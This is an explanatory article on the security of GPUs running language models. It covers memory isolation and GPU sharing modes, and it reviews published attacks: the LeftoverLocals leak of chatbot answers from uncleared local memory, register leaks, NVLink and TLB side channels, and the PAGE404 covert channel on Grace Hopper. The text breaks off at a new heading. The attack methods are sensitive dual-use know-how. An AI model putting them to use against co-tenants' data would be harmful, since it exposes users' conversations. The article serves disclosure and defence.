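# The security of GPUs and other AI accelerators: memory, sharing and the software beneath a model

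## How a model reaches the accelerator, and who shares it

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images and which does thousands of simple calculations at once. Google's TPU is another. A large language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. When the model runs, it combines those weights with numbers that represent a user's text, and both have to be in the accelerator's memory or close to it. Someone who can read that memory may be able to copy the model or reconstruct what users wrote, and someone who can write to it can change the model's answers.

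Accelerator security covers the hardware and software between such a person and that memory. Most of the software is general infrastructure, such as a driver, numerical libraries, compilers, and tools for packaging and starting programs. It does the same work for a weather simulation as for a chatbot. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the path runs through CUDA, the company's platform for writing and running GPU programs. Other makers' chips have equivalents.

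### One request, from the server to the GPU and back

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the text arrives at a serving program on the host, which is the computer's ordinary processor (CPU) and its memory. The serving program splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model treats as units. It usually groups the request with those of other users, so that the GPU can process them together, and passes the batch to a framework such as PyTorch. None of this needs special rights on the machine. But the serving program holds every user's text in readable form and has access to the model's weights, so an attacker who takes it over may not need to attack the layers beneath it.

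The framework turns the model into a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. For operations that need a lot of computation, it calls a numerical library such as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. The library contains GPU kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU. (An operating-system kernel is something different: the privileged core of a system like Linux.) The framework and the library both run inside the serving program's process, so they have the same permissions and can access the same users' data.

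The software running a model calls the CUDA runtime to allocate GPU memory, copy data and launch GPU kernels. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes the runtime as a layer on top of a lower-level interface, the driver API. The driver API is an ordinary library, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* says is installed with the driver.

Below that library, the kernel-mode part of the driver runs with the higher privileges of the host's operating-system kernel and serves every process that uses the GPU. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it allocates GPU memory, submits commands, switches between programs, moves data in and out, and sets up the tables that keep one process away from another's memory. While a mistake in the serving program exposes that program's users, a mistake in the driver can expose everyone on the machine, so NVIDIA's comparison of the driver to "the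 operating system of the GPU" is fair.

Lin and colleagues name two privileged parts of the GPU itself. The GPU System Processor is a small processor that runs NVIDIA's firmware and manages the rest of the GPU, and the memory management unit translates addresses and enforces access rules. The GPU kernel that does the multiplication has the lowest privilege and can reach only the addresses that the driver has set up for its process.

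The driver may also produce some of the code that runs. Developers can ship GPU code as a finished binary for a particular generation of chips, or as PTX, an intermediate assembly language. The driver compiles PTX when the program loads it and caches the result. The GPU may therefore execute instructions that are in none of the files the library's maker shipped, and an operator who checks only those files has not checked those instructions.

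The GPU kernels produce a score for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another round. In the simplest scheme, a thousand-token answer takes a thousand rounds, and the weights and intermediate results stay in GPU memory throughout.

### The memories, and the tables that divide them

Where data sits on a GPU determines who else might reach it. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes the chip as a collection of streaming multiprocessors, small processors that each have their own arithmetic units and fast memory. A GPU kernel runs as many threads, often millions, grouped into thread blocks. The registers are closest to the arithmetic units and hold the working values of single threads. A small on-chip scratchpad is the next closest, and the threads of a block use it to exchange data.

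The names for that scratchpad are easy to confuse. NVIDIA calls it shared memory, while OpenCL, a programming standard for many makers' chips, calls it local memory. OpenCL's sense of "local memory" is the one that matters for research on leftover data. In CUDA, the same term means space that belongs to one thread and lies off the chip, as a table of memory types in *Protein alignment algorithms with an efficient backtracking routine on multiple GPUs* shows.

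Each multiprocessor also has a first-level (L1) cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. All the multiprocessors share a larger second-level (L2) cache, which according to NVIDIA is 40 MB on the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. The model's weights are stored in device memory, which NVIDIA also calls global memory. This is the largest memory, made up of separate chips that hold tens or hundreds of gigabytes.

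Page tables, rather than this hierarchy itself, assign each piece of device memory to one customer. Every process that uses the GPU works with virtual addresses, and the memory management unit looks each one up in that process's page table to find the physical location. The process cannot reach an address that is missing from the table. According to Lin and colleagues, each entry in NVIDIA's tables holds a physical page number and a few flags, including one that makes the page read-only and two bits that show whether the page is in GPU or host memory. The tables are stored in GPU memory, in the same kind of memory cells as the data they protect. Anyone who manages to alter an entry can point it at somebody else's page.

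A GPU exchanges data with its host by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing host memory itself instead of having the CPU copy each byte. A device with unlimited DMA could overwrite the operating system, so the host has an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the addresses a device may reach. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) traces how this works with a newer feature, the Address Translation Service. The GPU sends a virtual address to the host, the IOMMU looks up the physical address, and the GPU stores it and uses it directly from then on.

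The IOMMU restricts where a device can write, but the driver must leave some of its own buffers open to the GPU so the two can communicate. If the driver acts on the data in those buffers without checking it, a corrupted GPU can do damage through an address it is allowed to use. Some machines also encrypt transfers to the GPU to prevent them from being read in transit.

### When the model does not fit

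So much data travels between the two memories because a model can be too large to fit in one GPU's memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 140 GB, but an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, has 80 GB. Newer chips have more memory. NVIDIA lists about 278 GB for a B300 configured as a single partition.

The weights are not the only large item. For every token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again for all later tokens. Storing them in a KV cache saves computing them again. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, has 80 layers and, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 8 key-value heads per layer (parallel units that each keep their own keys and values). Each head has dimension 128, a figure that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026)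 gives for the later Llama 3.1 model of the same size. With 2-byte values:

2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB per token

A conversation of 32,768 tokens then needs 10.7 GB. Meta's engineers had already reduced this by having the model's 64 attention heads share keys and values. Without sharing, the same conversation would take about 86 GB, more than an H100 holds. Memory use also grows with the number of requests in a batch. *DAK* (2026) estimates that the cache of a 70-billion-parameter model can easily pass 100 GB with 16 requests of 100,000 tokens each. That estimate is cautious, since the formula above gives about 524 GB.

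Operators can spread a model over several GPUs. They can also offload, which means keeping part of the weights or the cache in host memory and copying it to the GPU when needed. Offloading slows generation, because the GPU has to read all the weights and the whole accumulated cache for each token. If 60 of the 140 GB sit on the host, they have to cross the link to the GPU for every token. That takes nearly a second over PCIe 5.0, the standard link between CPU and GPU, which carries 64 GB a second. It takes about 0.13 seconds on Grace Hopper, an NVIDIA module that joins a CPU and a GPU with a link carrying 450 GB a second in each direction.

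According to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), loading 50 GB of cache takes 800 milliseconds from host memory and 15 milliseconds from the GPU's own memory. The paper also gives the example of asking the 405-billion-parameter Llama model a short question about a 65,000-token document that is already in the cache. Fetching the cache takes about 500 milliseconds, and computing the new tokens takes 12.8 milliseconds. Delays like these are relevant to security because they are large, depend on what the user is doing, and are easy to time.

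Offloading also leaves users' data in more places. *DUAL-BLADE* (2026) describes how the serving system FlexLLMGen handles a cache too large for GPU memory. FlexLLMGen creates two files per layer, one for keys and one for values, so an 80-layer model has 160 files. Data goes by DMA into pinned host memory (which the operating system will not move), then into files that the operating system buffers and later writes to a solid-state drive. Intermediate results from one conversation can end up in GPU memory, in pinned memory, in the operating system's buffers and on disk, but the GPU's page tables protect only the data in GPU memory.

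A program can also let the driver move data between host and GPU memory. Unified virtual memory (UVM) gives the CPU and GPU one address space. When a GPU thread touches a page that is still on the host, the GPU records a fault and interrupts the CPU. The driver reads the record, has the GPU's copy engines fetch the page and updates the page tables, and the thread then repeats its instruction. When GPU memory is full, the driver moves the least recently used pages back to the host. Grace Hopper adds hardware counters that prompt the driver to move frequently accessed pages before any fault occurs. The driver does this in privileged code that serves every tenant, meaning each of the customers or users who share the machine and do not trust each other.

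### Ways to share a GPU

Many models have far fewer than 70 billion parameters, and a GPU that runs one of them is mostly idle. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* gives the example of speech models that occupy a whole GPU but use a fraction of its memory. Sharing a GPU saves money, and NVIDIA supports several ways to do it. The table lists them along with the alternative, a whole GPU for each customer.

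| Arrangement | How it works | What a tenant has to itself | What tenants have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Processes take turns on the whole GPU | A turn, and a virtual address space | Memory capacity, caches, the effects of a crash, the driver |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Several processes run on the GPU at the same time | A virtual address space | Multiprocessors, caches, the effects of a fatal fault, the driver |
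| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The hardware divides into as many as seven partitions | Multiprocessors, part of the L2 cache, memory and the paths to it | The driver, if tenants are in containers |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU) | Each virtual machine gets a virtual GPU | A fixed amount of memory and a driver inside the virtual machine | The manager on the host; also the multiprocessors, if the virtual GPUs take turns |
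| Whole GPU | One customer at a time | The entire device | The host, and whatever the last customer left behind |

Time-slicing is the weakest of these, though how weak depends on the product. One version is for Kubernetes, software that distributes containers (packaged programs that run separately but share an operating-system kernel) over a group of machines. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says this version has no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning about memory and compute. That seems to conflict with the separate address spaces that Lin and colleagues describe for processes that take turns. Page tables probably still stop one process from reading another's memory, but nothing reserves a share of the memory for each, and a crash can spread. Virtual GPUs can also take turns, and for those NVIDIA claims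 "strong hardware memory and fault isolation".

MPS is better suited to cooperating processes than to unrelated ones. By default, it serves one Linux user at a time. Its clients have separate address spaces, but a fatal fault in one ends the work of others, sometimes even on other GPUs. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example in which client A uses the first GPU, client B uses the first and second, and client C uses the second. A fault in A brings down C, although they share no GPU, because B uses both. Another mode lets different users connect to one server, where they all appear as root, the system administrator. NVIDIA warns operators to be sure they can safely disregard isolation between users before turning this mode on.

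MIG comes closest to separate GPUs on one chip. NVIDIA gives each partition its own L2 cache banks, memory controllers, memory buses and ports on the chip's internal network, so that one tenant's heavy use should not slow another's. But tenants may still share the software above the hardware. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that tenants with separate partitions in separate containers still call the same driver. Virtual GPUs would give each tenant its own driver inside a virtual machine, but the researchers found no support for this on Arm-based machines such as Grace Hopper.

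A customer who is given a whole GPU doesn't share it with anyone else at the same time. The host usually passes the device through to a virtual machine, whose own driver then has direct access to it, as NVIDIA describes. But a customer who administers the virtual machine also controls that driver, and so starts with more power over the GPU than someone who only runs CUDA programs. This makes anything that carries over from one customer to the next more important.

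### Channels and attackers

Isolation can fail directly, when one program reads or changes another's data. It can also fail through a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing, from which one program learns about another. For example, if two tenants share a cache, a spy program can fill part of it with its own data, wait, and then measure how long it takes to read that data again. Slow reads mean that the other tenant's program has pushed some of the data out. The spy never sees the victim's data, but it may be able to infer from the pattern of delays which model is running or how long a prompt is.

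In a covert channel, two programs that the system is supposed to keep apart deliberately use the same kind of signal to communicate. Researchers measure the channel's speed in bits per second and its error rate. Communicating this way is easier than spying, because the sender can make its signal as clear as possible. A fast covert channel therefore proves that the isolation is incomplete, but not that an unsuspecting victim leaks anything useful. An attacker who has smuggled code into a workload with no network connection could also use a covert channel to get data out.

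Published attacks on accelerators start from quite different positions:

- A co-tenant runs its own programs on the same GPU or the same machine. Lin and colleagues and Nazaraliyev and colleagues both assume this attacker, with ordinary CUDA code and no administrator rights. In a cloud the attacker must first land next to the victim. Earlier research has shown ways to do that, but it remains a real condition, and a provider that never puts two customers on one machine takes it away.
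- An untrusted container image comes from a customer or a public collection. Tools on the host, some of them with high privileges, have to read its settings and connect it to the GPU before it starts, and a flaw in those tools can let the image out of its container.
- A remote client can only send requests to a server that runs a model. This attacker needs no account on the machine and no place on the GPU, so a flaw within reach of such requests exposes the largest number of systems.
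- A poisoned model file does its harm when a framework loads it or a compiler translates it. The victim starts the attack by using a model from someone else.
- An operator with physical access can open the machine and attach equipment to it. Ordinary cloud security trusts this person. Confidential computing, which runs code in hardware-protected memory, promises customers that they need not.

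## Leftover data in GPU memory: LeftoverLocals

In September 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, reported that GPUs from several makers did not clear their local memory, the on-chip scratchpad, between programs. A GPU kernel could read whatever the previous kernel had left there, even if it was another user's. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) publicly disclosed the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2023-4969, on 16 January 2024.

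### How one program reads another's leftovers

GPUs generally run one GPU kernel to completion before starting the next. Each GPU kernel has exclusive use of the scratchpad while it runs, and the next one then gets the same physical memory. Programming standards do not guarantee that the contents survive, but the affected systems did not reliably erase them. Page tables do not protect the leftover data, because they do not cover the scratchpad.

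Trail of Bits tested for the leak with two small programs. A "writer" fills local memory with a known value. A "listener" declares local memory without initialising it and copies the contents to device memory, where the CPU can search for the known value. The listener is fewer than ten lines of code and doesn't need administrator rights, only permission to run GPU programs through a common interface such as OpenCL, Vulkan or Apple's Metal. The attack worked between different users of one machine and between containers. Programming standards don't define the result of reading uninitialised memory, but these platforms neither check for such reads nor log them, so a victim is unlikely to notice.

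How much leaks depends on the size of the chip. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card for desktop computers, has 84 compute units (AMD's counterpart to streaming multiprocessors) with 64 KB of local memory each:

84 × 65,536 bytes = 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 MB

That matches the 5.5 MB per GPU invocation that the researchers report. They also report 181 MB for each query to a language model with 7 billion parameters and 33 layers. Since 33 times 5.5 MB is about 181 MB, a "query" here seems to mean one pass through the model, which produces a single token.

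### From pieces of a matrix to a readable answer

Language models are exposed because of the way GPUs multiply matrices. A fast routine cuts the matrices into tiles and copies each tile into local memory, where the threads can reuse it without going back to the slower device memory. A listener that runs between two layers therefore finds pieces of both the model's weights and the numbers derived from the user's text. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), a paper version of the disclosure, puts the amount recovered at about 2.5 MB of each per layer.

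This is too little to copy the model, since many layers have weights and inputs of hundreds of megabytes. Over 33 layers it adds up to around 80 MB of weights, which the researchers consider enough to recognise which public model the victim is running. They assume this is easy and do not report testing it. An attacker who recognises the model can then download all of its weights.

The model's last layer then gives the answer away. It multiplies a large weight matrix *W*, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, by a short vector *h*, which holds the result of all the earlier layers:

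scores = *W* × *h*

In the researchers' set-up, *W* took about 128 MB and *h* about 4 KB. The multiplication uses *h* for every row of *W*, so an efficient routine keeps the whole vector in local memory, where a listener can capture all of it. The attacker, who already has *W*, repeats the multiplication and takes the token with the highest score. Each new token has its own *h*, so the listener has to catch the right moment for each one.

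The attack as demonstrated works only against models whose weights are public, because the attacker must multiply *h* by *W*. It recovers the model's answer but not the user's question, though the question is often easy to guess from the answer.

The researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter model called WizardLM on the RX 7900 XT with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own hardware. Their version of llama.cpp kept partial sums, rather than the vector *h*, in local memory during the last multiplication, so they replaced that one routine in the victim's software with their own. Sorensen and Khlaaf say their routine is closer to normal practice in fast GPU code, and that a more complicated calculation would have worked against the original. They may well be right, but they demonstrated the reading of a conversation only on a program they had adapted, while they demonstrated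 the leak itself on unmodified devices.

Trail of Bits describes the recovered text as precise and gives no accuracy rate. It does explain the errors:

- Some tokens appeared twice, because the listener ran twice before the model had computed its next token.
- Others were missing, because the listener did not get its turn right after the last layer.
- Junk tokens appeared when the listener mistook other data for *h*.
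- A damaged copy of *h* could produce a word related to the right one. In the published example, "Facebook" appeared wrongly in a text that named companies such as Google and Amazon.

The most misleading of these errors replace a word with a related one, because the result still reads well. Someone could follow a conversation from such a transcript but could not trust a particular name in it. Software that picks tokens partly at random would cause more errors, because the scores alone do not show which token it picked.

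### Where a listener could run

The attacker has to be on the same machine, reading leftover GPU memory while the victim's model runs. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users and on Windows and Mac desktops. The company thought large cloud providers were unlikely to be exposed, because they tend to give a customer the whole GPU or divide it with virtual GPU technology, but it found too little documentation to be sure. On phones, the researchers could not get a background app to use the GPU while another app was in front, so they had to run the two apps side by side or switch quickly between them.

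LeftoverLocals most clearly applies to a shared server at a university or company, where many people have accounts and the GPUs are not NVIDIA's. Sharing also seems to be common in clouds. *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) notes that Google's Kubernetes service lets up to 48 tenants use one GPU, but that limit doesn't show how many of the tenants are strangers to each other.

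### What the makers did

Trail of Bits reported the flaw on 8 September 2023 to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities among companies. The researchers moved publication from 11 December 2023 to 16 January 2024 because vendors wanted more time. The paper's tables list 14 devices from seven makers (its text gives the number as 11), and eight of them leaked.

| Maker | Test result | Response by early 2024 |
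|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on all three GPUs | Confirmed the flaw, still looking for a remedy |
| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | No reply until three days before publication, then confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two phones | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on one phone, but Google found it on other devices | Fix in its December 2023 driver kit |
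| Arm | Unexplained non-zero values on three devices | Examined the values and ruled out a leak |
| NVIDIA | No leak on a GeForce RTX 4070 | Said that the flaw did not affect its devices |
| Intel | No leak | No reply |

Apple did not tell the researchers which of its older devices had received a patch. When they tested again on 10 January 2024, the iPad no longer leaked, but the MacBook still did. Google added protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs to ChromeOS, its laptop operating system.

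AMD's fix has taken the longest, and it matters most for servers. The researchers didn't test any of AMD's data-centre GPUs, but AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, lists the company's Instinct accelerators among the products that need the fix. The fix is a new operating mode in which processes take turns on the GPU and the GPU clears its registers between them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, a small program called a cleaner shader wipes the local memory as well as the registers.

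AMD leaves this mode off by default, so installing the new driver does not stop the leak unless an administrator also turns the mode on. AMD expects the mode to slow down machines on which several processes would otherwise use the GPU at once, and to slow them more as the number of processes grows. It expects a smaller slowdown from clearing the memory, and gives no figures for either. These expected slowdowns make the default understandable for a gaming PC with one user, but on a server with many users, protection depends on an administrator who may never have heard of the flaw.

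AMD released its fixes product by product, starting in May 2024 with a driver for the MI300X, one of its main accelerators for AI. *Vulnerability in AMD GPU kernel* (2025), from the server maker Bull, lists fixed versions for two other accelerators used in Bull's machines, dated November 2024 for the MI300A and January 2025 for the MI250, a year after the disclosure. The Windows fix for the RX 7900 XT, the card used in the demonstration, came in June 2025. For the older RX 5000 and 6000 cards on Windows, AMD's July 2025 revision still gave October 2025 as a target.

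On Linux, developers have been adding the cleaner one chip family at a time. *drm/amdgpu/gfx10* (Shanmugam, 2025) extended it to an older family in May 2025. *drm/amdgpu/gfx11*, also by Shanmugam, covers a newer chip and turns the cleaner on only if the GPU's firmware is recent enough. Chips that this part of the driver does not recognise get no cleaner. To find out whether a machine is safe, an administrator therefore has to check the chip, the driver, the firmware and the setting.

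Public trackers may not show whether the flaw has been fixed, either. Keshri (2023) opened an entry for it, *CVE-2023-4969 hw*, in the tracker of Red Hat, a major Linux distributor. In September 2025 the entry was still marked "NEW" and listed no fixed version. It may be out of date, so this doesn't show that Red Hat's customers are exposed.

### Why clearing the memory is hard to verify

Users who cannot wait for a fix can change their GPU kernels so that each one overwrites its local memory with zeros before it ends. Trail of Bits recommends this but warns that a compiler may remove the added code. Compilers speed programs up by removing work that has no effect on the result, and nothing in the kernel reads the zeros it writes at the end. The compiler does not take into account that another user's program might read that memory next, so it may delete the clearing step. The program still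 gives the same answers without that step, so ordinary tests of its output would not reveal that the protection is gone.

A programmer can mark the memory as "volatile", which tells the compiler to keep every access to it. To confirm that this worked, someone has to inspect the finished machine code. That is difficult on a GPU, because the driver often produces the code when the program loads and few tools exist for analysing it. A later driver could also compile the same source differently. When the researchers wrote their listener, compilers tended to remove its odd-looking reads of uninitialised memory, and the researchers found ways around this by trial and error.

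Most users did not write the GPU kernels they run. The code that uses local memory is usually deep inside a numerical library, and someone who runs a chatbot may not know which routines use it. A compiler could automatically add code to clear local memory. WebGPU, the interface that gives web pages access to the GPU, already initialises local memory and checks that programs stay within their arrays, and a WebGPU listener saw only zeros even on vulnerable devices. But these checks slow programs down, and a compiler bug could defeat them. The researchers would prefer a fix in a lower layer, such as the driver.

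Drivers can also fail to wipe local memory safely. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already wiped local memory on AMD GPUs when Trail of Bits ran its tests, but the RX 7900 XT still leaked. Mesa did the wipe in a separate GPU kernel queued after the user's own, so another user's listener could run between the two and read the data first. A wipe is safe only if nothing else can run between it and the user's kernel. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* describes a newer AMD design in which the firmware that schedules work on the GPU does the wipe, which should close that gap.

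Clearing also fails when a program keeps more copies than its developers know about. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested this in the host memory of llama.cpp. They sent requests from 12 users in turn to one running server, each with a unique marker in the text, then searched the server's memory. They found 110 copies of text from 11 of the users. They next patched the program to erase its KV cache and several other structures that held the text. The number of copies fell to 78 and the amount of readable text fell by 69%, but they could still recover something from 11 users. The remaining copies were in places the patch did not cover, such as buffers that the program had outgrown and released. Erasing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. Moving part of the model to a GPU did not remove the copies on the host.

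### An old problem, mostly on NVIDIA's GPUs

Researchers had known about uncleared GPU memory for a decade. *CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) reported several such leaks on NVIDIA GPUs. One involved register spilling, where a GPU kernel needs more registers than it can have and the system puts the excess in device memory. A program that requested far too many registers could receive someone else's memory. Two rounds of this recovered 64 KB from a victim that had allocated 32 MB. Sorensen and Khlaaf also cite two studies from 2014, one that found leaks on a GPU in a virtualised environment and one that reconstructed web pages a victim had viewed.

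*Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) explains that an operating system may not erase memory as soon as a program releases it, but it guarantees that the next program to read that memory finds zeros. GPUs managed their own memory and gave no such guarantee. Remedies were also known. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) lists a proposal for drivers to reset the memory used for spilled registers after releasing it.

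Trail of Bits suggests that this research may be why NVIDIA's GPUs passed its test, since the company had already dealt with such leaks. This is a plausible guess. The evidence that NVIDIA is unaffected is a test on one consumer card and the company's own statement, and it covers only local memory.

On the day LeftoverLocals became public, Pustelnik and colleagues reported that some GPUs also fail to clear their registers before starting a program. Apple's and Qualcomm's GPUs generally left old values in place. On NVIDIA's, the researchers could recover only values that the earlier program had just written to memory, and only some of those. They used the flaw to reconstruct the output of language models, though an attacker must know the victim's model and write machine code by hand. The study covered only those three makers, but AMD responded with its own bulletin, *Uninitialized GPU Register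 Access*, which offers the same optional mode as a remedy. Anything a chip keeps for speed and does not reset can leak the same way, including the access counters on Grace Hopper, which survive a program's exit.

### Had nobody reviewed the stack?

Trail of Bits concluded from its discovery that many parts of the machine-learning stack "have not been rigorously reviewed by security experts." The evidence for this is strong in the case of clearing local memory. The problem had been in the literature since 2013, the test takes a few lines of code, and four makers were still shipping GPUs that failed it. The Vulkan specification forbids implementations from breaking an operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory, but the researchers knew of no portable test for whether a GPU complied.

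One flaw in one kind of memory is not enough to support the claim about "many parts". GPUs from Arm, Intel and NVIDIA passed the same test, so the neglect was not universal even in this layer. A leak in hardware and drivers is also weak evidence about the quality of the serving programs and libraries that run on top of them.

Ibrahim and colleagues later tested the part of llama.cpp that reads model files. They fed it damaged files and ran more than 12 million automatically generated tests in 24 hours, and found no crashes or memory errors. They caution that a day of testing covers only some of the possible inputs. They also found that a llama.cpp user with a valid key could load another user's saved conversation, and this worked in all 200 attempts. No one had documented that flaw before, and finding it required no knowledge of GPUs.

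*An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) classifies about 300 issues, judging from its percentages, and 7 of them involve improper memory access. In one of the other cases, bitsandbytes, a library that compresses models, reused index data from an earlier batch, so a later batch could get wrong results. This resembles LeftoverLocals inside a single program, but it was found because someone was investigating incorrect output. People examine these libraries mainly to check whether they compute the right numbers. That kind of checking would miss a leak like LeftoverLocals, which leaves the numbers correct.

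## Memory offload as a leak: PAGE404

Erasing memory between programs does not stop side channels, because the spy reads none of the victim's data. Many side channels depend on contention, which occurs when two programs need the same hardware or software and one has to wait or loses its place. *PAGE404*, by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, reports this kind of leak in the mechanism that moves data between host memory and GPU memory on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper. Other researchers had already found it in several other shared parts.

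### Caches, links and translation buffers

Servers with several GPUs often connect them with NVLink, a fast NVIDIA link that lets a program on one GPU use another GPU's memory. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues found in *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) that data fetched this way is cached in the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory, not the GPU that requested it. A spy can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU, fill part of that GPU's cache over the link and time its own reads, without running anything on that GPU. On a server with eight P100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA model, two cooperating programs used this method to send 3.95 megabytes a second with an error rate of 1.3%. The researchers also used the timings to identify which application was running on the other GPU and to work out the number of neurons in one layer of a machine-learning model.

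The link also leaks information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) showed that when two programs use the same NVLink connection, a transfer of only 4 bytes by one can delay the other by more than 10%. Their covert channel reached 70,590 bits a second with 4.78% errors on a Google cloud machine. On the same machine, they used the delays to tell 18 applications apart. Their F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and is 100% when there are none, was nearly 97% when the victim used two GPUs and about 73% when it used eight.

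The researchers found a second leak in NVLink's performance counters, which NVIDIA provides for tuning programs. Some of these counters report the combined traffic of everyone using the link. NVIDIA has released a driver patch that can restrict access to them, but a customer who controls the driver in a virtual machine can install an older version. Using the counters, the researchers identified which of 50 animated characters a program in another virtual machine was drawing, with an F1 score of about 89%. They had rented one four-GPU machine and split it into two virtual machines themselves, so the experiment does not show that Google places different customers on the same machine in this way. Blocking the counters would not be enough when both programs run in the same virtual machine, because the researchers still scored above 83% using delays alone.

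Those attacks go from one GPU to another. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, a separate group (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) published what they believed was the first such attack between MIG partitions of a single GPU. Looking up an address in the page tables is slow, so a GPU keeps recent results in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). All the partitions share the last-level TLB, although NVIDIA had said that each partition has its own path through the entire memory system. One tenant can therefore push out another's entries and slow its lookups.

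Programs normally make little use of the last-level TLB, so the sender in a covert channel has to create contention on purpose. On Puzl, a commercial cloud that rents out MIG partitions, the researchers sent up to 31,000 bits a second with about 99.8% accuracy, and more than 25,000 while tenants were training neural networks on the GPU. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but the researchers had heard nothing more when the paper appeared in November 2023.

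MIG prevents tenants from pushing each other's data out of the L2 cache. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on an H100, but also found that memory barriers in one partition affect the others. A barrier is an instruction that makes the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones, and every GPU kernel launch triggers some. While one tenant launched kernels continuously, a particular kind of read in another partition took about 0.7% longer. This delay was steady enough for a spy to detect the launches. The spy could then use their pattern to identify the victim's language model and estimate how many tokens the model had processed.

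*Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the PCIe connection to the host, which MIG partitions also share. Each of these attacks relies on a resource that MIG does not divide. Grace Hopper's newer method of moving memory adds another shared resource.

### How Grace Hopper decides which pages to move

On Grace Hopper, which NVIDIA sells as the GH200, the GPU can read offloaded weights or KV cache directly from host memory without causing a page fault. This works well for data it needs once, but data it needs constantly should be in GPU memory, so the GPU counts its accesses to each region of host memory. When a count reaches 256, the default threshold, the GPU writes a notification into a buffer and interrupts the CPU. The driver then has a 64 KB page copied to GPU memory. The program continues to read the page from the host until the copy is ready.

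To find out how many counters there are, Nazaraliyev and colleagues accessed a test page almost 256 times, accessed other pages, and then gave the test page the last few accesses needed to reach 256. The page moved only if its counter still held the earlier count. After about 360 to 380 other pages, it generally did not move, because the GPU had given its counter to one of them. The same happened when the other pages belonged to a process in a different MIG partition, so the partitions share the counters.

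More exact measurements revealed 256 counters in eight sets of 32. The GPU chooses the set from the page's physical address, and each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, or 32 pages of 64 KB. An access to any of these pages raises the count, but the driver moves only the page the GPU accessed last. When a new region needs a counter in a full set, the GPU first replaces counters with very low counts, then generally the least recently used one.

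For these measurements, the researchers needed a modified driver that a real attacker would not have. When a page moves to the GPU, Linux reclaims its place in host memory. If the page later moves back, it gets a new physical address, and its new counter may be in a different set, so the researchers could not repeat a test on the same set. They changed NVIDIA's open-source driver to return each page to its old address. The covert and side channels needed only ordinary user rights, and an attacker can skip the mapping because the paper already describes how the counters work.

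The counters also keep old counts. The driver resets them when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU, but not when a program ends. In one test, a program accessed a page 128 times and exited, and a second run accessed the same physical memory another 128 times. If a third program kept the GPU in use between the two runs, the page moved, which showed that their counts had added up to 256. On a shared GPU that is rarely idle, the counters may go a long time without a reset. The researchers say a spy could use leftover counts to estimate a victim's number of accesses to within 5%, but they present this as a direction for future attacks.

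### The first leak: evicted counters

In the first covert channel, the receiver accesses one of its own pages until the count is just below the threshold, then pauses. To send a 1, the sender accesses enough of its own pages to take over the counters in that set. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then makes its last few accesses and checks whether the page has moved by timing a read, since reads from GPU memory are faster. If the page has moved, the counter was undisturbed and the bit is 0; otherwise, the bit is 1. The receiver needs a fresh page for each bit because it cannot trigger the same move twice.

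The sender and receiver have to use the same set of counters, but ordinary programs cannot see physical addresses. The researchers got around this by using the very large memory pages in the GH200's version of Linux. Each page covers 512 MB of contiguous physical memory, enough to include regions for all 256 counters. The two programs still have to agree on a set, and the paper describes three ways to do that. One works only if no other program claims a large page at the wrong moment. That was easy to ensure in the experiments, since the researchers had the machine to themselves, but would be harder on a busy server.

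With messages of 10,000 random bits, the channel reached 8,500 bits a second at an error rate of 1.5%. Using two sets at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits a second and the error rate to about 5%. The speed did not quite double because the receiver requested more page moves, which had to queue in the driver.

### The second leak: delays in the driver

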